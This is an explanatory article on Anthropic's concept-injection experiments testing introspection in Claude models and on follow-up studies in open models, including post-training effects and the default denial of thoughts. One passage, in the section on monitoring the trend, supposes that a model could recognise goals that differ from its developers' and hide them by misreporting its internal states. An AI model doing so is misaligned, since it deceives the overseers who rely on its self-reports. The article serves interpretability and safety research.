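# Jack Lindsey on how introspective ability varies across Claude models and post-training

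## How injected thoughts are used to test introspection

Jack Lindsey leads the "model psych" team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and holds a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience from Columbia University, according to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. In October 2025 he published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose main finding is that Claude models can sometimes report what is going on inside them. Lindsey planted a concept such as "bread" in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best of the nine public models tested, reported a thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials under the best settings. Lindsey calls this ability introspective awareness. He avoids "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction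 overtones, according to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025).

Asking a model about itself in ordinary conversation would not have shown whether it can introspect. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can give a convincing report of its inner workings even if the report has no basis in them. Such a report is usually called a confabulation. In an example from Scientific American, researchers traced how Claude does simple arithmetic and found a process quite unlike the one children learn at school, but when asked how it had solved an equation, Claude gave the textbook explanation.

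More conversation with a model does not help test its introspection, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives the general reason. A model's explanation of an answer comes from a separate computation that runs after the answer exists and may not use whatever produced it. If a researcher changes the answer by a known manipulation and the explanation leaves the manipulation out, the transcript doesn't show whether the second computation never used the real cause or used it without naming it.

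Lindsey got around this by putting a known state into the model and then asking about it. The idea came partly from Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly released in 2024 after turning up the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, the model brought every answer back to the bridge, mostly without any sign of noticing that something was odd. But it occasionally broke off and started over, once in the middle of an apple pie recipe. Lindsey wondered whether a model that can notice its own strange output might also notice the strange internal state behind it.

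### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means that the description depends causally on the state and would have been different if the state had been different. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but the description isn't grounded because the model can repeat the phrase from training without inspecting its state. The third is internality, which means that the state influences the description inside the model rather than through words the model has already written. A model pushed to talk about one topic may recognise its obsession after a few sentences, but any reader could infer the same thing from those sentences.

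The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define, and Lindsey explains it with a thought experiment. A researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is accurate, the internal state caused it, and no earlier output revealed the answer. But the model had no representation of its own state before it produced the word. To meet the fourth criterion, the report has to derive from an internal representation of the state as a state, something like "a thought about love", rather than from the impulse to say the word.

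The paper does not demonstrate such representations directly, which Lindsey names as an important limitation. The evidence is indirect and rests on the wording of the question. A model asked whether it notices an injected thought must answer yes or no, and an injection that pushes it towards "bread" does not in itself push it towards "yes". That requires a further step, which Lindsey, speaking to VentureBeat, called "this one step of meta". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on open models, makes the same distinction: a model can name the concept by reading out the injected activity, but to detect an injection it must work out whether its internal state fits the context. Later researchers have kept the four criteria. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies all of them to a new task in which the visible text stays fixed and only the hidden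 activity changes.

### The procedure, step by step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, and concept injection changes those numbers while the model is running.

To get a concept vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activity at one layer, on the last token before the answer begins. At that point the model is about to talk about bread, but its activity also reflects the rest of the situation, such as the form of the request and the fact that an answer is due. Lindsey therefore makes the same recording for 100 other words, such as "desks", "gondolas" and "enigmas", and subtracts the average of those recordings from the one for "bread", which leaves the part specific to bread.

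Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a replication on two large open models, write the operation as two formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are:

v = a_concept − a_baseline

h′ = h + α · v

In Lindsey's version, a_concept is the activity recorded for the word "bread", a_baseline is the average activity over the 100 comparison words, and v is the concept vector. The symbol h is the activity the model would ordinarily have at the chosen layer on a given token of the test, α is the injection strength, and h′ is the altered activity passed to the next layer. All of these except α are lists of numbers of the same length, and they are added number by number. At a strength of 2, the injection adds twice the difference between the activity recorded for "bread" and the baseline.

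The test opens with a message from someone who claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and plans to do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the assistant, the sender asks, under the heading "Trial 1", whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the answer. Control trials use the same text with no injection.

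The injection continues while the model answers, so the word "bread" is likely to appear eventually whether or not the model has noticed anything. Lindsey has another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each answer under rules that account for this. A trial succeeds only if the answer is coherent, reports a thought, and then names the right concept or one close to it. An answer fails if it opens with "bread", or if it denies any injected thought, mentions bread, and only then changes course. "Yes, I detect a bread" would also fail, because it suggests a physical loaf rather than a thought. The instructions are more lenient about phrasing. Their examples of acceptable answers include "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, which is hard to distinguish from the bare impulse in the "love" example. Some successes could therefore meet the grading rules without meeting the fourth criterion.

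### Trials and scores

Lindsey used 50 concept words, including "dust", "origami", "secrecy" and "bread", and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, drawing the concepts at random. With only 50 trials, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Each model's headline figure also comes from its best layer and strength, and picking the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the success rate somewhat.

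Lindsey compares models by their success rate minus their false positive rate, which is the share of control trials in which a model reports an injected thought although there was none. This difference, here called the net score, penalises a model that reports injected thoughts too readily. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials in which it reports a thought | 10 of 50 (20%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
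| Injection trials in which it also names the right concept | 8 of 50 (16%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Control trials in which it reports a thought | 0 of 100 (0%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Net score | 16 points | −10 points |

The eager model names the planted concept nearly twice as often but still scores far worse, because it also reports thoughts that nobody planted. However, the subtraction counts a success only when the model names the right concept, but counts any "yes" in a control trial as a false positive. The eager model answers yes in 70% of trials with an injection and 40% without, so its answers carry some information about whether an injection took place, which a negative net score hides. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* avoids this problem by reporting the detection rate separately and comparing it with the false positive rate. The choice of measure hardly matters for the public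 Claude models, since none of them gave a false positive in 100 control trials. It matters more for base models and some of the unreleased helpful-only variants, which answer yes far more often.

### How layer and strength change the result

In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaks at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Most of the other Claude models also peak in the second half, though not always as sharply. The best layer varies more among open models. For Gemma3-27B, the best setting in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* was layer 37 of 62, about 60% of the way through, at strength 4. Lederman and Mahowald tried injection layers from 20 to 90 in Qwen3-235B. They found that detection was highest at layer 30 (54% of coherent answers), but correct naming was highest at layer 70 (14%).

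Lindsey takes each concept vector from the same layer into which he injects it. A layer can therefore do badly because the activity recorded there represents "bread" poorly, or because later layers do not process the disturbance in a way that leads to a report. Opus 4.1's peak reflects both factors, and the layer-by-layer results cannot separate them, so the peak does not show where introspection happens.

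Strengths 2 and 4 gave the best results in Opus 4.1 and were roughly tied. At lower strengths, the model usually denies detecting anything. The injection may be too weak to notice, but that cannot fully explain the denials, because some concepts go unreported at strengths that are sufficient for others. In some trials, the concept plainly affects the answer even as the model denies detecting it. When "ocean" was injected, the model once denied having an injected thought, then said that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Lindsey treats such cases as clear failures, but allows that the model may have registered something that another mechanism, such as a habit of refusal, then hid.

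Injecting a concept too strongly causes what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept takes over the answer and the model no longer reports on it as a thought. When "dust" was injected, the model remarked on a faint speck of dust as if one were in view, and when "vegetables" was injected, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, the text becomes garbled.

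Injection in late layers produces a different kind of failure. The model may mention the concept without reporting an injected thought, or notice the thought only after writing the word. In one such trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", called this odd, and then correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. This is graded as a failure because by then the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

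A successful answer usually includes claims that the test can't check. When "constellations" was injected, Opus 4.1 named the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey regards as verified only that the model detected the injected concept and named it. The rest may be embellishment, perhaps prompted by the talk of thoughts and minds in the opening message.

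### Concept types and random vectors

Some concepts are easier to detect than others. Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of five categories (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs) and injected them into Opus 4.1 at its best layer and strength 2. The model detected abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition" most often, but it had some successes in every category. Lindsey infers that any mechanism the model has for detecting anomalies may respond only to disturbances in certain directions.

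Lindsey used random vectors, which represent no concept, to test whether any large enough disturbance would make a model report an injected thought. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until the random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that size it reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Size alone therefore does not explain the results with real concepts, which came at strengths of 2 and 4. Lindsey also found no general shift towards "yes" in a separate control with unrelated yes-or-no questions. At strength 4, concept vectors with their sign reversed were about as effective as the originals, although it is unclear what the reverse of a concept such as "bread" would mean to a model. Lindsey could find no pattern in the words that Opus 4.1 offered for random and reversed vectors, which included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". He suspects that the model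 made up these words, but thinks that it may still have detected a real disturbance.

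## Lindsey's case that introspection grows with capability

Most of the detailed results come from Opus 4.1, but Lindsey compared nine production models, meaning Claude models as released to the public. From newest to oldest, they are Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, an updated Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. Within a generation, Opus is the largest model and Haiku the smallest. Lindsey notes that this is also roughly their order by capability. The main exception is Opus 3, which outperforms the 3.5 models in some areas. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine, generally did best, so introspection may improve with general capability.

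### How firmly Lindsey makes the claim

Lindsey makes the claim more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the results section, he reports that Opus 4 and 4.1 perform best, but that performance among the other models does not correlate strongly with capability. In his summary of the main findings, he goes further and takes the two models' lead as a sign that greater overall intelligence helps introspection. In the abstract, he calls the ability highly unreliable but adds that it "may continue to develop" as models improve. In the closing discussion, he calls for careful monitoring of "the trend toward greater introspective capacity in more capable models".

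His interviews vary in the same way. He told Axios that Anthropic was seeing "increasing signatures" of cognitive functions that people have historically thought of as very human. But when Transformer asked about the future, he said "there's not a clear trend line". VentureBeat described a clear trend, but in the reporter's words, not Lindsey's.

Lindsey also told Transformer that it was interesting that the ability "emerged without training", meaning training aimed at introspection. Models never encounter concept injection during training, so the mechanism that detects an injected thought must have developed for some other purpose. The paper suggests candidates that would help a model predict text, such as tracking how likely each token was given the text before it, or representing what the characters in a text are thinking. A model that improves at such tasks might also become better at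 reporting its own states. This would explain why general capability helps, but Lindsey offers these mechanisms as speculation and does not test them.

Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "on hard mode" because the task was unlike anything in training and the model had to do all its introspection in a single pass through its layers. The 20% success rate may therefore understate how well the same models could do on more natural tasks. He also expects training models to introspect could take them to "a whole different level". Such an improvement would show that introspection can be trained, but not that it grows with general capability.

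### Why Lindsey wants the trend monitored

A model with reliable access to its own states could explain its decisions faithfully, report how uncertain it is and point out flaws in its reasoning. Lindsey told Transformer that it is dangerous if one part of a model does something harmful while the part that answers questions has no information about it. But better access could also help a model recognise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and then hide the difference by misreporting its internal states. If that happened, Lindsey writes, the most important task of interpretability research might become building "lie detectors" to check models' reports about themselves.

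In both interviews, Lindsey said he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in a video review quoted by Transformer that good introspection could be "super useful". He added that it could also make models more likely to decide to be unsafe, and better at it. Lindsey told VentureBeat that, for now, people should not trust models' accounts of their own reasoning.

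### Injected thoughts

In the main test, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded 20% of the time, and some other models succeeded less often. There were no false positives in 100 control trials, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 3%, which is still too low for a general readiness to say yes to explain the Opus results.

Lindsey also injected concepts while asking simpler questions, such as "What are you thinking about?", without explaining the experiment. The three Claude 4 models (Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4) named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models, all of which are older. This result therefore fits a capability trend better than the main test does. However, it is weaker evidence of introspection because, as Lindsey acknowledges, a model could name the concept merely from an impulse to say the word.

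Even the best model's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", again without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers hinted at the injected concept. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described grand concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure". Lindsey lists the use of only one or a few question formats per experiment as a limitation of the paper. A ranking of models based on one format may not hold for another.

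### Telling thoughts from text

An injected concept might work like a hallucinated input, so that the model treats "bread" as a word it has read. To check this, Lindsey gave models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and injected an unrelated concept on the sentence's tokens. In one version, he asked the model what word it thought about when reading the sentence, and in the other, he asked it to repeat the sentence. A model passed only if it did both correctly.

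Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the first answer by choosing the most closely related of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original word for word. Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best, but all the models scored well above chance. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was the same as in the main test, about two thirds of the way through, which suggests that the two abilities share some mechanism.

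Lindsey doesn't find this result especially surprising, since earlier research had found abstract representations in the middle and late layers that differ from the words of the input. He finds it interesting that a question about "thoughts" gives the model access to these representations while it can still read the sentence. But the test does not ask the model to notice that anything is unusual, so it is easier than the main test and provides weaker evidence of introspective awareness. The result is also fragile, since removing the words "Answer immediately" from the request reduced the Opus models' performance substantially.

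### Disowning words put in the model's mouth

People who use Claude through its API can write part of its reply, which is called a prefill. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then prefilled the answer with a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

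A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using its activity from before the answer, which reflects what it was about to say. To find out whether models use the earlier activity, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey also injected a different, randomly chosen concept to control for the mere presence of an injection. Injecting "bread" only after the prefill did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence, to make sure the injection had not simply overwritten what it had read.

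To compare models, Lindsey measured how much the injection reduced how often each model disowned the word. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Many other models showed some reduction, but each model's figure is the largest found across all layers and injection strengths, so small reductions in the weaker models mean little.

The effect in Opus 4.1 peaked slightly past halfway through the model, and injection at the layer that worked best in the two earlier tests was not effective. Lindsey concludes that introspection relies on several mechanisms, with different ones used in different situations. This complicates the idea of a single ability that grows with capability. A quirk in one mechanism also would not explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 consistently lead on tests that depend on different layers. Their advantage probably has a broader cause, which could be general capability or something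 else the two models share, such as their post-training.

### Thinking about a word on instruction

The last test concerns control over internal states rather than reports about them. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence and, while writing it, either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. He then measured how closely the model's activity on each token of the sentence matched the direction of that word's concept vector.

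Every model represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. Most models also did so when told not to think about it, but less strongly. Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Lindsey says this ability may not require introspective awareness.

Here, older and less capable models typically showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think", but a larger gap need not mean better control. In all the Claude 3 models, the word was still represented above the baseline in the final layer, where it can influence what the model writes next. Lindsey interprets this as something like an impulse to say the word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it could no longer influence the output.

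That could be a more refined form of control, but Lindsey also gives a simpler explanation. More capable models may be more certain about the next word of the sentence, and the representation of that word may overwhelm everything else in the last layers. The fading would then result from better text prediction. This test therefore does little to support the claim that introspection grows with capability.

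### How much the comparison can show

The main evidence for a trend is that Opus 4 and 4.1 outperform the other Claude models. Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so the two are closer to one data point than to two independent ones. Claude models also differ in many ways besides capability, which Lindsey says makes it difficult to pinpoint the cause of any difference in performance. A controlled comparison would vary one factor, such as size, and keep the training the same.

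Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, as a calculation not found in Lindsey's paper shows. A model that succeeds in 10 of 50 trials has a success rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. If a second model succeeded in 5 of 50, its rate would be 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 21%. The difference of 10 percentage points would have an interval from about −4 to 24, so a single run of 50 trials can't reliably separate two such models. It can separate a model with 10 successes from one with none, whose interval would end at about 7%.

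This uncertainty also weakens the evidence against a trend. If the seven other models have low success rates that differ by only a few points, noise could easily change their order and hide a real relationship with capability. The data do not show a steady rise, but the lack of a strong correlation among these models does not rule one out.

The bias from reporting each model's best layer and strength can be as large as the differences between models. If a model's true success rate is 10% at each of ten settings, and each setting gets 50 trials, the best of the ten results will average about 17%. The bias grows with the number of settings that work about equally well, so it should be smaller for a model with one sharp peak, like Opus 4.1, than for a model with a broad plateau. Reporting results from fresh trials at the chosen setting would remove the bias.

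### Claude models released after Opus 4.1

Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and public evidence on later Claude models is thin. The most relevant results are in Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers mainly studied Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They looked for directions in a model's internal activity that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They estimated these directions by averaging over a thousand varied texts, to separate a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context.

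They then adapted the injected-thoughts test. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and wrote the beginning of its answer to say that it had detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely choice for the thought was "elephant". When the researchers injected the direction for another word while the model was reading the question, it named that word in most trials. For example, injecting "lightning" led the model to name lightning when it had to say what the thought was, but not earlier in the answer.

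This success rate can't be compared with the 20% for Opus 4 and 4.1. The researchers supplied the claim that the model had detected an injected thought, so the model only had to identify the concept. The experiment doesn't show whether newer Claude models notice injected thoughts more often than Opus 4.1 did.

The study helps show which part of a concept vector makes a report possible. The researchers made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into two parts. One part was a combination of the word directions they had found, and it accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Injecting this part produced correct reports nearly as often as injecting a pure word direction. Injecting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at strengths several times higher. A low success rate in Lindsey's test could therefore partly reflect how little of the injected vector is in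 a form the model can put into words.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to supporting a trend. When the researchers told models to think about something while copying unrelated text, the target concept appeared among the words the model was ready to output in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to rise with model size. In Lindsey's version of the task, less capable models typically showed the larger gap between "think" and "don't think". The two findings are compatible because the first experiment measures how often a concept becomes available for report, while Lindsey's measures how much the concept's strength changes with the instruction. But merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so the rise with size may not reflect deliberate control.

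Outside researchers cannot settle the question by repeating Lindsey's test on newer Claude models, because injection requires access to a model's internal activity. In *LLM Introspection*, a review of the first year of injection experiments, Shiller (2026) similarly says that the models most likely to be able to introspect are inaccessible to anyone outside the leading companies. He argues that researchers with access should have to show that their models differ from the open ones that others can test.

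## The case that post-training explains the differences

Learning to predict text produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant with a character and habits of refusal. Two models with equally good access to their internal states could score differently on the injection test because post-training taught one of them to deny having thoughts. To look for such effects, Lindsey compared the production models with base models and with unreleased "helpful-only" variants. A helpful-only variant has the same base as its production counterpart, but Anthropic post-trained it to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty.

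### Base, production and helpful-only models

The base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness.

The production models gave no false positives, but some older ones were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Variants that refused less did better. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had success rates significantly above their false positive rates. But some other helpful-only variants often reported thoughts nobody had planted. The helpful-only Opus 4 also gave false positives, most often naming "apple" or "elephant".

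The two models in each pair share a base, so any real difference between them must come from post-training. This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, but it does not explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 lead the production models, which have different bases. Lindsey says in a footnote that the gaps among post-trained models could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

### Ability and willingness to report

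Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model's ability to notice an injection from its willingness to say so. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard account. An observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and says yes when it exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence on trials with and without a signal, measured in units of its spread. If H is the share of signal trials with a yes and F is the share of other trials with a yes, then:

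d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5. With a threshold that allows 0.1% false positives, it would detect about 6% of injections. With one that allows 10%, it would detect about 59%. The gap between the detection and false positive rates would grow from under 6 points to nearly 49 without any change in ability. A reluctant production model may therefore be better at detecting injections than its score suggests, and a helpful-only variant may score higher only because its threshold is lower. But changing the threshold can't help a model with zero sensitivity, because it reports an injection equally often whether or not there is one.

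The threshold also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts came from AI, rather than 20%, moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons but changed sensitivity little on average. Lindsey's prompt tells models that half of the trials contain an injection, so production models that never report an injection in control trials apply a very strict threshold.

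### Two readings of the gap

Post-training may build the introspective ability, or it may only determine how much of an ability formed in pretraining shows. Lindsey leans towards the pretraining explanation when he writes that different post-training strategies can elicit "underlying introspective capabilities" more or less effectively, but his data fit both. The base models could also have some sensitivity that the net score misses because it requires correct naming.

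Signs of introspective ability in base models would be the best evidence that post-training reveals the ability rather than creates it. Finding that a post-trained model can introspect better than it usually does is weaker evidence, because post-training could have created the ability and then partly suppressed it.

### Preference training in OLMo

Uzay Macar and colleagues looked for the stage at which the ability appears in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, published in March 2026 with Lindsey as a co-author. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. After pretraining came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains,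 DPO adjusts the model directly from these pairs, without a separate model to score answers. The quantity it minimises is:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scaling factor. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

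OLMo's base and SFT versions often answered yes in control trials and did not distinguish them from injection trials. The DPO version was the first to combine almost no false positives with moderate detection. Macar and colleagues then did their own short training runs, each on 5,000 preference pairs, to find out which part of DPO mattered. The table shows the main results at layer 25 and strength 4. All runs started from the SFT version unless marked otherwise.

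| Version or training run | Detection minus false positives (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| New DPO run | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| SFT on the preferred answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
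| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, because training on good answers alone was not enough. The subject of the answers mattered less. Training on any one of eight subject areas gave a positive difference, from 3.8 points for safety data to 14.9 for multilingual data. The negative values mean that injection made the model less likely to say yes, perhaps partly because injection can garble an answer, which the grading counts as a no.

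These results favour the view that post-training builds the ability, since a stricter threshold alone could not make the SFT version discriminate. However, 5,000 pairs unrelated to injected thoughts seem unlikely to build a detector from scratch. DPO may instead have connected the model's answers to signals already in the model. DPO also doesn't fully explain the ability in other models. The same kind of training on the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, gave a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own post-trained version.

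### What OLMo can do before post-training

Two studies found that OLMo models can report some disturbances before any post-training. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity on one of two sentences, by adding random noise or setting random parts of the activity to zero, and asked the model which sentence was affected. The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B did better than chance, and every later version exceeded 95%. When they showed the model a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain but did not lower its ability to detect disturbances.

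In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed. In the best setting, with the disturbance at the first layer, the base version of OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. At layer 6, accuracy was 37.7%. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the model's answers were still at chance, but a simple classifier trained on its activity could already locate the disturbance 98.3% of the time. The signal was therefore present long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without post-training.

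Both results favour the view that post-training reveals something already there, but the task is easier than Lindsey's because the model can compare sentences and doesn't have to decide whether anything unusual happened. Rubin and colleagues note that they did not test the yes-or-no detection that appears with DPO. A base model might carry the signal but lack a standard for judging a single case.

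### The default "no" in Gemma

In Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features, components of the model's activity that researchers can examine and change separately. "Gate" features in later layers push the model towards answering no. The most important gate also responds to ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic "no". An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes.

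To test this account, the researchers reset about 200 gate features to their no-injection values during injection trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving the gates their injection values in control trials raised the rate of reported thoughts to as much as 25.1%. The evidence carriers are individually weak, and resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

Gemma's base model answered yes about as often in injection trials at strengths up to 4 (39.5% to 41.7%) as in control trials (42.3%), so it had essentially no sensitivity to injections. The main gate also responded much more weakly to injections than in the post-trained model. This is the best evidence that post-training builds part of the mechanism. But the researchers identified features in both models with a tool trained on the post-trained one, which could miss a mechanism that is organised differently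 in the base model.

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing 500 concepts into those that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and those it detected less often. They took the average difference between the two groups as the candidate "yes" direction. When they replaced the well-detected concepts' values along that direction with those of poorly detected concepts, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they left that direction alone and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%, which suggests that both the direction and the rest of the vector matter.

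The researchers also subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference in both directions. If a single direction controlled the answer, Gemma could detect at most one of the two injections. Gemma detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones. Resetting the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards yes also had no meaningful effect on detection. A general push towards yes therefore cannot fully explain Gemma's results.

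### What post-trained models do not show by default

Post-training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also trains them to deny having internal states. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activity tied to refusals, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked after this change, so the default "no" is not simply a refusal.

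The 63.8% can't be compared with the 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which counts only trials in which the model also named the concept. By that stricter measure, Gemma improved from 4.6% to 24.1%. Subtracting the false positives leaves a net score of about 17 points.

A lower threshold for reporting injections could account for the whole improvement. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.8 after the removal, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. Before the removal, d′ would have been at least as high if the true false positive rate was about 0.1% or less, which is hard to distinguish from the measured 0%. On this interpretation, the model noticed injections just as well before but was less willing to report them.

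Macar and colleagues found further support by training five post-trained models on about 1,000 preference pairs. Detection at strength 2 improved in all five, with false positives near zero, when the preferred answers affirmed that the model had something functionally similar to human internal states and the rejected answers denied it. Training on tentative language had no effect, and training on emotional language caused many false positives.

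In another experiment, they trained a single bias vector, a fixed set of numbers added to Gemma's activity at one layer. They used 400 concepts and supplied the correct answers. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 points and the success rate by about 55, with no false positives. The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't carry information about whether an injection took place. That information must already have been in the model, and the vector made the model use it.

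Prompting can have a similar effect without any training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. With a plain prompt, the average probability of a yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%.

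A lower threshold alone can't explain this change, because d′, calculated from these figures, rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. The researchers also estimated what the model would answer from its activity at earlier layers. The signal for yes appeared around layer 48, peaked near layer 60 of 64, and then dropped sharply. The prompt may therefore have let more of an existing signal reach the answer.

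Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress the signal, but that pretraining or the unfamiliarity of the question could also be the cause. They did not test these explanations. The effect of the explanatory document also varies between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. When the researchers asked Qwen more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text helped more than the document did. The results show that Qwen can report more than it does by default, but not whether its base model could do so.

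### Training models to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven post-trained open models to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. Training raised the detection rate of the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, from 7.9% to 95.5% on 121 concepts it had not been trained on. The model named the concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false positives.

This training produced a specialised skill. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the model detected vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and it almost never detected random directions. A general ability to notice anything unusual would not be so selective. Training at full strength also cut the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, so it changed far more than the model's tendency to say yes.

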